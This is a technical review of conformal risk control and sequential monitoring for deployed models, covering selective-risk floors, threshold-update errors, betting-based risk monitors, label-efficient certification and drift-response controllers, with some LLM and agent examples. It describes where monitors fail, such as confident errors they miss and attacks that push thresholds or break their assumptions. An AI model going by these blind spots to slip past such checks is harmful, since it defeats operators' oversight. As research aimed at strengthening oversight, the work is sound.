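Rolling risk control counts a withheld answer as zero loss, so it limits a filter's marginal risk (the share of all answers that are released and wrong) but not its selective risk (the share of released answers that are wrong). If it holds marginal risk at 10% and the filter releases one answer in five, half of the released answers are wrong.

The rule even tends to raise selective risk, because it counts each withheld answer as a success and lowers the threshold in response. This continues until enough failures get through to bring the average failure rate back up to α. If the system would fail more than a share α of the time without a filter, marginal risk settles near α, and selective risk settles near α divided by the share of answers released.

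Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, derives how many answers any method must withhold to keep selective risk within α. Let μ be the base risk, the average loss if the system released every answer, and let p be the share of answers it releases.

1. Released answers have an average loss of at most α, so they contribute at most αp to μ.
2. Withheld answers have a loss of at most 1 each, so they contribute at most 1 − p.
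3. Therefore μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which rearranges to p ≤ (1 − μ)/(1 − α).

The share withheld, 1 − p, is then at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α).

In one of Kotte's cases, a model with 72 billion parameters extracts the names of people, places and organisations from news articles in the CoNLL-2003 dataset, with a base risk of 0.24. To meet a target of 0.10, it has to withhold at least 15.6% of its answers (0.14/0.90). Suppose that 240 of 1,000 answers are wrong. Withholding 156 of the wrong answers leaves 84 errors among 844 released answers, just under 10%. Withholding 140 wrong answers would be enough to meet the same target for marginal risk. A model with 3 billion parameters has a base risk of 0.42 on the same task and has to withhold at least 35.6% of its answers.

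More calibration data or a tighter statistical bound can't lower this floor. To reach it, a system needs a score that ranks wrong answers below right ones. If the score is unrelated to the errors, a system with μ > α can meet the target only by withholding every answer. If no single answer can have a loss above some M < 1, the floor rises to (μ − α)/(M − α), because each withheld answer then removes at most M of loss. An operator can estimate μ on a small labelled sample before attempting any certificate, but has to estimate it again after a shift because μ depends on the population of inputs.

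### Kotte's experiments

Kotte tested six open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on eight datasets covering name extraction, question answering, multiple-choice questions and data extraction into JSON. The losses measure accuracy, not harm. The tests covered 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, with up to six scores and four targets from 0.05 to 0.20.

Without any shift, a fixed threshold based on Hoeffding's inequality was certified in 51 configurations, and one based on a betting test was certified in 80. None of the certified configurations exceeded its target on the test data in the main run. JSON extraction, where base risk averaged only 0.033, accounted for 47 of the 51 certificates and 72 of the 80. For the other tasks, the base risk was usually well above the target, so the floor was high.

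Kotte then compared fixed thresholds with an online update under three kinds of shift.

- **Temporal shift.** Kotte calibrated on the first 60% of a dataset and tested on the rest. A fixed threshold violated the target in 15 of 25 configurations (60%), and the online update in 1 of 25 (4%). Only some of the datasets are in date order. Others follow the order of source documents or subjects.
- **Gradual decline.** Kotte repeated difficult examples up to three times as often. Violations with a fixed threshold rose from 8% to 56%, while those with the online update stayed below 12%.
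- **Transfer between datasets.** Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, for example moving from news articles to social media posts. With a target of 0.10 for selective risk, both the fixed threshold and the online update failed in 14 of 16 transfers. The online update failed in 14 at each of seven step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1.

All 16 transfers had a base risk between 0.40 and 0.84, so the floor required the system to withhold at least a third of its answers. The few runs that met the target withheld everything or nearly everything. Kotte concludes that adaptation can't overcome an infeasible target. The floor supports that conclusion, but the way the online update works makes the experiment a poor test of it.

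### The sign of the printed update

Kotte's system releases an answer if its score is at least λ, and the printed update is

λₜ = λₜ₋₁ + γ(α − effₜ),

where effₜ is the loss of a released answer and 0 for a withheld one. A failure makes the bracket negative, which lowers the threshold and releases more answers. This is the opposite of rolling risk control. The sign matches the rule of Gibbs and Candès, where it is correct because their working level becomes stricter as it falls, so Kotte may have carried it over to a threshold that becomes stricter as it rises.

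The appendix repeats the same sign in its pseudocode and in a theorem that refers to the formula as the implemented update. The main text also explains that a loss above α lowers the threshold. The theorem is still correct as algebra, because the updates cancel with either sign, but it assumes that the threshold never reaches the ends of its permitted range. Rolling risk control pushes the threshold away from those ends, whereas the printed rule pushes it towards them, because failures lead to more releases and more failures, and a run of withheld answers leads to more withholding.

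The transfer results appear to come from the rule as printed. The table shows four of the 16 runs, at a step size of 0.01. Its last column gives μ − α, the smallest share that a system would have to withhold to bring even its marginal risk down to 10%.

| Transfer and model size | Base risk | Share withheld in Kotte's run | Smallest share for 10% marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| News to social media, 3 billion | 0.53 | 1% | 43% |
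| News to Wikipedia, 14 billion | 0.51 | 5% | 41% |
| Trivia to search queries, 14 billion | 0.75 | 8% | 65% |
| News to social media, 72 billion | 0.40 | 100% | 30% |

In the first row, a rule that tightens after failures would raise the threshold by about 0.0043 per prompt while it released nearly everything. It would cross the whole range of scores within about 230 prompts. The social media dataset has 1,287 examples, so such a rule couldn't have withheld only 1% of them. The results at different step sizes are also evidence against such a rule. Averaged over the 16 transfers, μ − α is 47%, and a larger step should bring a correct rule closer to its target sooner. But in Kotte's runs the average share withheld fell from 59% at the smallest step size to 26% at the largest.

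The 14 failures are therefore not evidence about adaptive conformal inference or rolling risk control as originally defined. A correctly signed rule would probably miss the selective target on these transfers too, but for a different reason. It would bring marginal risk to about 10% while releasing at most 70% of answers, so at least 14% of the released answers would be wrong. The floor is unaffected because its derivation uses no update rule.

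The fall from 60% to 4% is harder to interpret. If the code used the printed sign, the improvement can't come from tightening the threshold after errors, but it could come from thresholds that drifted upwards until the system withheld almost everything. Kotte doesn't give the share withheld in those 25 configurations, or state whether the 4% refers to marginal or selective risk. Without both details from a corrected run, the result is weak evidence that online adjustment works under gradual shift.

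### When only released answers have labels

In many services the operator learns whether an answer was wrong only if a user received it. This affects selective risk but not marginal risk, where a withheld answer has a loss of 0 by definition.

If the operator applies the correctly signed update only after released answers, the cancellation bounds selective risk: after N released answers, their average loss is at most α + (1 + γ − λ₁)/(γN). But once the threshold passes the highest score, the system releases nothing, so no labels arrive and the threshold never moves again. If an attack pushed the threshold that high, the system would keep withholding every answer after the attack ended. To find out whether conditions have improved, the operator has to release some answers and risk more failures, or pay for labels on withheld ones.

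Kotte states as a theorem that, against an adversary, only a procedure that never releases an answer can guarantee, with any positive probability, that the average loss of released answers stays within α at all times. The adversary can wait for the first released answer and make it a failure, which immediately brings the average to 1.

The proof of this result never uses the fact that withheld answers lack labels, so it doesn't support Kotte's view that missing labels cause the result and full labelling would avoid it. The same adversary would defeat an operator who labels every answer, since no operator sees an answer's label before deciding whether to release it. The theorem shows that no guarantee can hold at every moment of an arbitrarily shifting stream. Missing labels cause the separate problem of the closed filter, where the operator can't learn that it is safe to reopen it.

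Kotte also built a monitor that labels every answer, including withheld ones, and releases an answer only at thresholds where the upper confidence bound on the risk so far is at most α. The design is close to Conformal Selective Acting. On the 16 transfers, the monitor had no violations because it withheld every answer. On easier streams, it released between 65% and 97% of answers and stayed within the target. The 65% came from JSON extraction with a base risk near zero, where the floor would have allowed the system to release everything. The monitor's guarantee covers the average risk so far among answers above a threshold, so the monitor too can lag behind a sudden change.

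### A proposal for certifying agents online

*Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios*, an AAAI 2026 workshop paper by Zhang and Kang, uses the term "online conformal certification" for a different procedure. It takes the losses of the last 100 interactions, finds the value that 95% of them don't exceed, and blends it with the previous bound at a weight of 0.2. The procedure never checks whether its earlier bounds failed, so the cancellation argument doesn't apply. Zhang and Kang offer no proof, but they cite earlier work for the claim that coverage remains approximately valid if the dependence between interactions fades with time. Adaptive conformal inference doesn't need this assumption about the data.

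The experiments cover coding and web browsing rather than the benchmarks of factuality, toxicity and policy violations described in the abstract. The coding agent Claude Code attempted 1,200 programming problems, and an answer counted as unsafe if it failed to compile, raised an exception or called a forbidden function. ChatGPT-Agent carried out web-browsing tasks, and a result counted as unsafe if it leaked sensitive data, visited an unauthorised site or broke a content policy. The experiments therefore measure policy violations only as part of a combined browsing score, and they do not test toxicity.

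The online bound covered the true risk in 93.7% of coding runs and 93.9% of browsing runs, slightly below the 95% target. Neither figure fits Zhang and Kang's definition of coverage as the proportion of 20 trials in which the bound held, because that proportion must be a multiple of 5%.

The bounds don't follow from the printed formula either. Each coding answer had a loss of 0 or 1, and about 14% were unsafe. The 95th percentile of these losses is 1, so a typical window would give a bound near 1, but the reported bound is 0.158. Without an account of how Zhang and Kang calculated these numbers, the experiments don't establish that the procedure works for coding or browsing, and they provide no evidence about toxicity.

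## Raising an alarm when risk exceeds its limit

A rule that adjusts the threshold after each error keeps running even when every threshold has become too risky. The operator therefore needs a monitor that raises an alarm when risk exceeds its limit. Several research groups have built such monitors from betting tests and confidence sequences, which the operator can check after every label. The monitors differ in their definitions of a violation and their assumptions about the shift.

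### Comparing deployed risk with the original risk

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test whether a deployed model's risk exceeds its original risk by more than a tolerance the operator chose in advance. Neither risk is known exactly, so the procedure bounds each one.

1. Before deployment, the operator computes an upper confidence bound on the original risk from a labelled sample of fixed size. This bound fails with probability at most δ/2.
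2. During deployment, the operator updates a confidence sequence for the average risk so far. Its lower end stays below that average at all times, except with probability at most δ/2.
3. The operator raises an alarm when the lower end rises above the upper bound from step 1 plus the tolerance.

A false alarm can happen only if one of the two bounds fails, so its probability is at most δ no matter how long the monitor runs.

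Suppose 10 of 1,000 calibration answers were harmful and δ is 5%. The exact binomial bound on the original risk is then 1.8%, and a tolerance of one percentage point sets the alarm line at 2.8%. If the original risk was 1%, the risk can almost triple without crossing that line. A larger calibration sample would bring the line closer to 2%. An operator who has promised a fixed target α can skip step 1 and use α as the line.

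The method needs bounded losses and independent observations, but the distribution may keep changing. The betting confidence sequence that Podkopaev and Ramdas use for constant risk isn't valid when the risk varies. For a drifting stream they use a different construction, which covers the average risk so far. This sacrifices little tightness, because in their simulations the betting version was tighter only for small samples.

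Because the monitor tracks an average, a long safe period delays its alarm. A change detector can shorten this delay. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies one to the same problem and shows that the expected delay is shorter when the rise in risk is larger. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) still compares the average deployed risk with the original risk.

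### Why harmless shifts raise no alarm

The monitor uses only the losses. If users start writing in another language and the system fails no more often than before, the average loss does not rise and the limit on false alarms still applies. A test for any change in the inputs would probably raise an alarm.

Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits, then tested it on images with motion blur, zigzag lines or shifted digits. With a tolerance of 10%, only the shift consistently led to an alarm, although it is arguably the mildest of the three changes to a human eye. In a second experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs and monitored a system that outputs sets of labels. Only the thickest fog consistently reduced coverage by more than the tolerance of 5%.

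They also simulated conformal test martingales, which accumulate evidence against the hypothesis that the data are exchangeable. These tests didn't detect a harmful shift that was present from the first observation, because the shifted data were exchangeable among themselves. When the distribution drifted slowly, the tests gave similar results whether the drift was harmful or harmless.

### One test for each threshold

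Timans and colleagues test the stricter hypothesis that in every round the expected loss on the next input, given everything seen so far, is at most α. This conditional risk can exceed α for an hour while the average since launch stays well below it, and a single round above α makes the hypothesis false. The test doesn't require independent observations.

The monitor keeps a separate betting wealth for each candidate threshold. The operator can use one label for all of them by computing the loss each threshold would have produced. For a release filter, this requires labels on withheld answers too. If only released answers have labels, the operator can monitor the threshold in use and stricter ones, but not laxer ones.

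The method rejects a threshold when its wealth reaches 1/δ. By Ville's inequality, a threshold whose conditional risk never exceeds α has at most a δ probability of ever being rejected. Every threshold starts as a candidate, and fewer remain as evidence of violations builds up. If none remain, no setting of the current model appears to meet the target, and the model needs a more substantial update.

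Timans and colleagues prove that the alarm eventually sounds if the conditional risk exceeds α in all but finitely many rounds. Their proof relies on the risk exceeding α by at least some fixed positive amount in those rounds.

They also estimate the delay in a simplified case. The conditional risk is at most α until round T and exactly α + μ afterwards, and the operator makes the same small bet λ in every round. In the worst case there are no losses before the change, and the expected delay is roughly

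ln(1/δ)/(λμ) + Tα/μ.

The first term is the time needed to grow the wealth from 1 to the alarm threshold, and the second is the time needed to recover what the bets lost during the safe period. Suppose the limit is 1%, δ is 5% and the bet is 0.1. If risk rises to 5% after 1,000 clean prompts, the formula gives a delay of 749 + 250, or about 1,000 prompts. If risk rises only to 2%, the delay is about 4,000 prompts. The derivation approximates the logarithm of the wealth for small bets, so the formula shows roughly how the delay scales but doesn't set a firm upper limit.

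### Delays in the experiments

Timans and colleagues ran three main experiments with α and δ both set to 0.1. They tested 101 candidate thresholds and repeated each experiment 50 times.

- **Outlier detection.** A classifier trained on everyday photographs flagged an image as an outlier if its prediction was too uncertain. The outliers were pictures of house numbers, and their share rose by five percentage points every 200 rounds. Wrongly flagged photographs and missed outliers both counted as errors.
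- **Satellite images.** A classifier trained on images from 2002 to 2012 output sets of possible land uses for images from 2013 to 2017. An error was a set without the correct use.
- **Ship turbine.** A model trained on a healthy gas turbine predicted a range for the compressor's wear as the equipment decayed. An error was a range that missed the true value.

The simplest baseline raises an alarm as soon as the average loss exceeds α, with no margin for sampling error, so it is not the full procedure of Podkopaev and Ramdas. A second baseline adds up the bets instead of multiplying them. A third computes the wealth with an empirical-Bernstein formula, which accounts for how much the losses vary. The table gives the average delay in rounds. Each round has one labelled example, and the window of recent data is 365 rounds for the satellite images and 50 for the others.

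| Experiment | Average loss | Betting wealth | Summed bets | Empirical-Bernstein wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier detection | 77 | 349 | 444 | 833 |
| Satellite images | 137 | 239 | 314 | 329 |
| Ship turbine | 146 | 394 | 438 | 1,077 |

The average loss was fastest because it often raised the alarm too early. Its false-alarm rate exceeded the permitted 10% at 71% of the thresholds in outlier detection, 3% of those for the satellite images and 9% of those for the turbine. The other three methods raised no false alarms in any run, which is fewer than the guarantee allows. For the summed bets, the paper's proof limits false alarms only at one time fixed in advance, so it doesn't establish the anytime-valid guarantee that Timans and colleagues claim for this baseline.

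With 50 labelled images per round, the betting monitor's delay in outlier detection fell from 349 rounds to 131. Those 131 rounds used 6,550 labels, so batches save time but not labels. In another test, with a sudden, severe shift and one label per round, the betting monitor's delay was 91 rounds. Most of that delay probably arose because the experiment allowed no alarms in the first 100 rounds.

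### Picking a threshold from those that remain

At launch the monitor has not rejected any threshold, even one that would release every answer. A threshold can remain because it is safe or because the monitor doesn't yet have enough evidence to reject it. An operator who always picks the laxest remaining threshold is therefore likely to pick an unsafe one.

The false-alarm guarantee holds over time for each threshold separately. If all 101 thresholds are safe and δ is 0.1, the monitor may reject about ten of them on average. Timans and colleagues therefore give no guarantee for a threshold that the operator picks again each round, and note that such a guarantee would require a correction for multiple testing.

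A Bonferroni correction would raise the wealth needed for rejection from 10 to 1,010. The chance of rejecting even one safe threshold would then be at most 10%, but unsafe thresholds would stay in the set longer. The correction limits only wrongful rejections, so a threshold picked from the set could still be unsafe.

Rolling risk control instead uses a threshold equal to the starting value plus the sum of γ(loss − α) over all rounds. Timans and colleagues interpret this as an implicit test because the sum is the same as summed bets with a constant bet γ. If the conditional risk stays at or below α, the sum doesn't grow on average.

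In rolling risk control, each loss comes from whichever threshold was in force at the time, so the sum of the losses is not evidence about any one threshold. A steady drift of the threshold towards its strictest setting is still a useful warning, but its false-alarm rate is unknown.

### No alarm is not a certificate

With a confidence sequence, a monitor raises an alarm when the lower end is above α and issues a certificate when the upper end is below α. Until either happens, the data support neither conclusion. After 100 clean prompts, the upper end of the half-bet confidence sequence described earlier is 5.7%. A monitor with a 1% limit would raise no alarm, even though the data are compatible with a risk more than five times that limit.

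Waiting longer doesn't always resolve the doubt. With the earlier alarm bet of 4.04, the wealth tends to shrink if a system fails 2% of the time, which is twice the permitted risk. If the system has failed at that rate from the start, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most about 45%, so more than half the time the operator would never get an alarm. Bets that adapt to the observed failure rate can avoid this problem, but they may still need a lot of data.

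The reversed test starts with no certified thresholds and adds each one when there is enough evidence that it is safe. Timans and colleagues offer it only for a distribution that does not change.

### Adapting to mild shifts

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adapts the monitor when the inputs change, to avoid unnecessary alarms. It builds on conformal test martingales, in which each new labelled example gets a score for how unusual it is, such as the size of the model's error, and a p-value based on where that score ranks among the calibration scores. An example that scores higher than all but nine of 999 calibration examples has a p-value of about 0.01.

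If the data are exchangeable, all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. To bet that small p-values will be more common, a monitor can multiply its wealth by 1.5 minus each p-value. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 1.49, and one of 0.99 multiplies it by 0.51.

WATCH runs two monitors of this kind, one of which tracks only the inputs. When the input monitor finds enough evidence of a change, the main monitor starts reweighting the calibration data by an estimate of q(x)/p(x), the ratio of new to old input densities. If the reweighted calibration data match the new data, the main monitor raises no alarm. If both monitors detect a change, Prinster and colleagues diagnose a covariate shift too severe for reweighting. If only the main monitor detects one, they diagnose a concept shift. When both kinds of shift happen together, this rule can misclassify the concept shift as a severe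 covariate shift.

WATCH additionally assumes that the estimated density ratio is correct. Its limit on false alarms applies only if that is true and the relation between inputs and labels hasn't changed. An alarm may therefore result from a wrong ratio while the model is still performing well. WATCH also doesn't test whether risk exceeds α, so the absence of an alarm gives no bound on the risk.

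The latest version of the paper also adds the condition that each new observation may depend on which values came before, but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues found that their main theorem is false without this condition, and they give a counterexample with three observations. The condition holds in the covariate-shift setting of their experiments, so they consider the practical claims unaffected. An attacker who chooses each prompt in response to the last answer would violate the condition.

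In an experiment with medical spending data, the inputs changed after 500 of 3,000 test examples, but coverage stayed above its 90% target. The standard monitor still raised an alarm, while WATCH adapted to the change and raised none. In another experiment, Prinster and colleagues brightened photographs to simulate increasingly severe shifts. The standard monitor raised an alarm even at the mildest level. WATCH raised none at the mild and middle levels, but did at the most severe level, where only 30% of images were clean.

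They also compared their detection times for harmful concept shifts with those of Podkopaev and Ramdas's methods. The table gives average delays over 200 runs. The sequential tests had at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The change detectors took an average of 20,000 observations to raise a false alarm.

| Dataset | WATCH, sequential test | Podkopaev and Ramdas, sequential test | WATCH, change detector | Podkopaev and Ramdas, change detector |
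|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was more than three times as fast as a sequential test, but most of that advantage disappeared when both methods ran as change detectors. Reweighting doesn't explain the speed, because standard conformal test martingales were just as fast. These martingales react to any change in the distribution of scores, whereas Podkopaev and Ramdas's method raises an alarm only when there is evidence that risk has risen. The poor results that Podkopaev and Ramdas found for shifts present from the start don't directly apply to WATCH, which compares new data with a calibration set from before deployment.

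Podkopaev and Ramdas, Timans and colleagues, and Prinster and colleagues ran their experiments on simulated data, images and tables of measurements, and none of the experiments used a language model. Prinster and colleagues leave foundation models and AI agents to future work.

### Monitoring without new labels

WATCH needs a label for each new example. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) removes that requirement for classifiers that keep updating themselves on unlabelled inputs. These updates can extend a model's useful life, but they can also reduce its accuracy to almost zero without visible signs.

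The method follows Podkopaev and Ramdas, but defines the deployed risk as the average over the successive versions of the model. As a proxy for the missing labels, the monitor flags a prediction as doubtful if the model's uncertainty (one minus the probability of its most likely class) exceeds a cut-off. After each update, the monitor chooses the cut-off again by running the new model on the original labelled calibration data.

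For losses of 0 or 1, the bound on risk comes from counting the flags.

1. The error rate equals the share of predictions flagged, minus the share flagged but correct, plus the share wrong but not flagged.
2. The method assumes that the average share flagged but correct in deployment is no higher than its share at calibration plus the average share of errors that the flags miss.
3. The average risk is then at least the average share flagged in deployment minus the share flagged but correct at calibration.

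The monitor can estimate both quantities in step 3 without new labels. If 3% of calibration predictions were flagged but correct, and 15% of deployed predictions are flagged, the average risk is at least 12%, before subtracting a margin for sampling error.

The assumption in step 2 can't be checked without labels. Suppose the flagged 15% consists of 10% unfamiliar but correct predictions and 5% errors, and another 2% of predictions are wrong but not flagged. The true risk is then 7%, so the lower bound of 12% is false and may set off a false alarm. The assumption fails because the 10% of predictions that are correct but flagged is more than 3% plus 2%.

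Schirmer and colleagues report that their monitor reliably detected risk violations and raised no false alarms across a range of datasets, kinds of shift and updating methods. They define it for classifiers with a fixed list of classes. For free text, where many answers can be correct, the operator would need a different measure of uncertainty and would have to show that it satisfies the same assumption.

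Even when the assumption holds, the monitor can miss a severe failure. Suppose an update makes the model wrong on 40% of inputs but highly confident, so that only 1% of its predictions are flagged, all of them errors. The assumption holds because no correct predictions are flagged. But the lower bound on risk is 1% minus 3%, which is below zero, so the monitor raises no alarm.

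## Renewing a certificate with few labels and acting when it lapses

A monitor without labels can miss failures that the model makes confidently, so an operator usually needs new labels to renew a certificate. These labels cost money and arrive late. At two minutes per answer, reviewing the 299 clean answers behind a 1% certificate takes about ten hours, and every renewal takes at least as long. If reviewers return the labels after two days, the new certificate describes the system as it was two days ago. A language model acting as judge is faster and cheaper than a reviewer, but its mistakes bias the measured risk.

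### Correcting a judge with human labels

Suppose 500 of 10,000 answers are harmful, a rate of 5%. A judge that catches 60% of harmful answers and never flags a safe one will flag 300 answers, or 3% of the total. An operator with a target of 4% would then certify a system whose true rate is above the target. More verdicts from the same judge would only narrow the confidence interval around the incorrect 3% estimate.

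If the operator knew the judge's detection rate, they could divide 3% by 0.6 to get the true harm rate of 5%. But the detection rate can change when the traffic changes. If a new attack doubles the harm rate to 10% and halves the detection rate to 30%, the measured rate is still 3%.

The operator can correct the error with human labels on a random subsample, without assuming anything about the detection rate. Suppose reviewers label 1,000 of the 10,000 answers. On average, they find 50 harmful answers, 30 of which the judge caught. The 20 it missed are 2% of the subsample, and adding this to the judge's 3% gives 5%. If the judge had also flagged safe answers, the operator would subtract their share of the subsample.

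The judge's verdicts still save human labels. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.42 percentage points, compared with 0.65 for the 1,000 human labels alone. Matching the corrected estimate's precision without the judge would take about 2,100 human labels. The subsample has to include answers that the judge passed, because reviewers who check only the 300 flagged answers would confirm every flag and find none of the 200 misses.

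### Choosing which answers to label

In a uniform random sample, most labels go to answers that are almost certainly safe. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro, 2024) presents a method that, when applied to a release filter, lets the operator label doubtful cases more often.

1. For each new prompt and draft answer, the operator picks a probability q of requesting a label. It may depend on the case and on all earlier results, but it can't fall below a fixed minimum.
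2. A random draw with probability q decides whether to request the label.
3. A labelled answer counts as its loss divided by q, and an unlabelled answer counts as 0.
4. For each threshold, the operator multiplies a betting wealth by 1 + bet × (α − weighted loss). The operator certifies a threshold when its wealth and that of every stricter threshold have reached 1/δ.

The division in step 3 is inverse-probability weighting. If q is 0.2, a harmful answer has one chance in five of getting a label and counts as 5 when it does, so it contributes 1 on average, as it would if the operator labelled every answer. Ville's inequality therefore still applies. The filter begins by withholding every answer and loosens as evidence accumulates. With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold it uses has a risk of at most α. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) uses a similar definition and also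 aims for the risk to approach α from below, so that the filter doesn't stay stricter than necessary.

The operator must bet less when weights are large, because one heavily weighted failure could otherwise make the wealth negative. Labelling a random tenth of the traffic therefore saves no labels. With a 1% target and δ = 5%, certification takes 2,995 clean prompts instead of 299, so the operator labels about 300 prompts either way.

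An operator can save labels by labelling a larger share of the prompts that a safety score marks as doubtful. Suppose a system fails on 0.5% of prompts, and all its failures are among the 10% marked doubtful. Labelling every prompt takes about 1,940 labels on average, as calculated earlier. Labelling all doubtful prompts and a random fifth of the rest takes about 950 labels, but requires 3,380 prompts. The 5% error probability doesn't depend on the safety score being right. If failures also occur among the other prompts, each one found counts as five, because only a fifth of those prompts are labelled, and this slows certification or prevents it.

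Xu and colleagues also use predictions of the loss, which may come from the model itself. The operator enters the prediction for every answer and, when a label arrives, adds the true loss minus the prediction, divided by q. If a judge's verdict serves as the prediction, the method makes the same correction as the human subsample above. A poor prediction slows certification but doesn't invalidate it. With an ideal prediction, the best q for each answer is proportional to the standard deviation of its loss. An answer with a 50% chance of being harmful should then be about five times as likely to get a label as one with a 1% chance.

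Xu and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a target risk of 10% and a labelling budget of 30% of the stream. With the same number of labels, the uneven policies came closer to the best threshold than labelling everything or labelling at random. The rate of safety violations always stayed below the permitted 5%. They list filters for language model output as an application but didn't test one.

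The proofs assume independent draws from one distribution, so an operator would have to restart the test after a shift. The method reduces the number of labels each renewal needs, but it doesn't detect when a renewal is needed.

### Measuring an average or searching for weak spots

The operator can also collect a pool of recent prompts and then decide which answers to label. *CELEUS* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) constructs an anytime-valid confidence interval for a model's average loss on such a pool. The model answers every prompt, and a cheaper surrogate model predicts each loss. In each round, the procedure picks one answer to label, favouring those where the surrogate is likely to be wrong. The estimate combines the known losses, the surrogate's predictions for all other answers, and an inverse-probability correction based on the newly labelled answer. The operator can stop labelling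 as soon as the interval is narrow enough.

An earlier method, Cer-Eval, uses the same data to divide the pool into groups and to compute the interval, but its proof covers only groups fixed in advance. In the experiments, *CELEUS* reached the required precision with 54% to 62% fewer labelled answers than the baselines. Part of this saving came from surrogates with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which reduced the number of labels by 10% to 23% compared with *CELEUS* without surrogates.

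To turn the interval for the pool into a certificate for future prompts, the operator must add a further margin that depends on the size of the pool. If half of a 5% error budget is used for this step, a pool of 10,000 prompts adds 1.5 percentage points on each side, even if the operator labels every answer. A 1% certificate would require a pool of about 22,000 prompts even if all the answers were harmless. Most of these prompts need no label, but they must be independent draws from the traffic the certificate will cover. The model must also be fixed before the operator collects the pool, so changing the model requires collecting a new pool.

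An average can hide a group of users for whom the system works badly. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, study auditors who look for such groups and choose each test case in light of earlier results. They define a failure mode as a group that makes up at least a set share of the traffic and has an average score below a set minimum. The audit tests two hypotheses with separate e-processes:

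- **The model's hypothesis** is that no failure mode exists. Rejecting it shows that the system has one.
- **The auditor's hypothesis** is that, within a budget of m labels, the auditor will find failing groups and from then on pick only from them. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this auditor's test.

Proving a failure mode can take very few labels. Suppose the minimum accuracy is 83% and the auditor bets that a group's accuracy is only 60%. Each wrong answer then multiplies the auditor's wealth by 2.35, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.72. If the group's accuracy is 60%, the wealth reaches 20 after 20 to 26 answers on average.

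A pass proves much less, only that from label m onwards at least one group the auditor picked met the minimum. A weak auditor may have picked the wrong groups. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass becomes equivalent to having no failure mode only as m grows without limit, and only if the auditor is certain to eventually find a failing group when one exists. They also prove that before label m, no anytime-valid test can pass a sound system more often than the test's permitted error rate. These results assume that the system doesn't change during the audit.

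The method was tested on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with simulated failures in advanced chemistry. An auditor who knew which group was failing needed only 15 to 25 labels. Auditors with a fixed sampling plan often passed systems that had a failure mode.

A second experiment used a language model that extracts patients' social circumstances, such as unstable housing, from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators on 88% of 2,268 comparisons, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. If the minimum acceptable agreement is 83%, the system passes on average but fails in some categories. An adaptive auditor, which retrained its predictor of failures after each label, learned to concentrate on the weak categories without knowing which category a case belonged to.

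### Drift2Act: choosing an action from a risk bound

None of these methods specifies what to do when a certificate can't be renewed. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati et al., 2026) describes Drift2Act, a system that uses a bound on recent risk to choose an action at each step.

1. It compares recent inputs with a reference set, using the model's internal representations and its uncertainty. From these signals it estimates the probabilities of four states: no drift, covariate shift, concept shift and drift confined to a subgroup.
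2. It takes a window of recent inputs, leaving out those too new to have labels, and requests labels for a uniform random sample.
3. It adds a margin for sampling error to the sample's average loss, which gives an upper bound on the average loss in the window.
4. If the bound is at or below the target, it chooses between doing nothing, requesting more labels, recalibrating the model's confidence scores and adapting the model to recent unlabelled inputs. It picks the action with the best expected benefit after costs, given the probabilities from step 1.
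5. If the bound is above the target, it abstains and hands inputs to a fallback such as human review. It also schedules a rollback to an earlier validated model or, if a recent rollback rules that out, retraining.

Abstention takes effect immediately, while rollback and retraining have waiting periods between uses. Retraining costs 12 units, a rollback 1.5, adaptation 1, abstention 0.3, recalibration 0.2, and each label 0.05.

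The proof covers windows whose true risk changes. Once a window has passed, its losses are a fixed list of numbers, and the only randomness is in which of them the system samples. The bound therefore needs no assumption about the drift. Window t gets an error probability of 6δ/(π²t²), and since these shares add up to δ, all the bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. The formula in the main text instead gives every window the full δ, which would let the total error probability grow across windows. The algorithm and the appendix have the correct version.

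Because of the division, late certificates require large samples. With the paper's target of 20% and δ = 5%, the system needs a sample of at least 371 answers to certify a window at step 1,000, even if none are wrong. If 10% are wrong, it needs about 1,630. Sampling without replacement from a short window would require fewer answers.

The bound describes past inputs, so it can lag behind a sudden change. Suppose the window holds 500 inputs, labels arrive after 50 steps, and the error rate jumps from 5% to 40%. Even with a negligible sampling margin, the average error in the window wouldn't pass 20% until about 265 steps after the jump. Retraining can also make the bound too low, because the system retrains on labelled examples that may still be in the window, and a model that has learned those answers will have a lower loss on them than on new inputs.

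The appendix also gives a bound on selective risk. It divides an upper bound on the share of inputs that are both answered and wrong by a lower bound on the share answered. If these bounds are 6% and 40%, selective risk is at most 15%.

Lamaakal and colleagues ran Drift2Act on three image streams with a label delay of 50 steps. The table gives their results for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. A violation is a step where the deployed risk is above 20%, and recovery time is the number of steps from the start of a drift until the risk returns to 20% or below.

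| Method | Total cost | Violations | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 |
| Abstain when uncertain | 9.8 | 14 | 160 |
| Drift2Act without the risk bound | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
| Drift2Act | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 96 |
| Adapt at every step | 58.0 | 3 | 74 |

Drift2Act had one violation on the first of the other two streams and none on the second, compared with 11 and 8 without the risk bound. Its total costs were 29.8 and 21.2.

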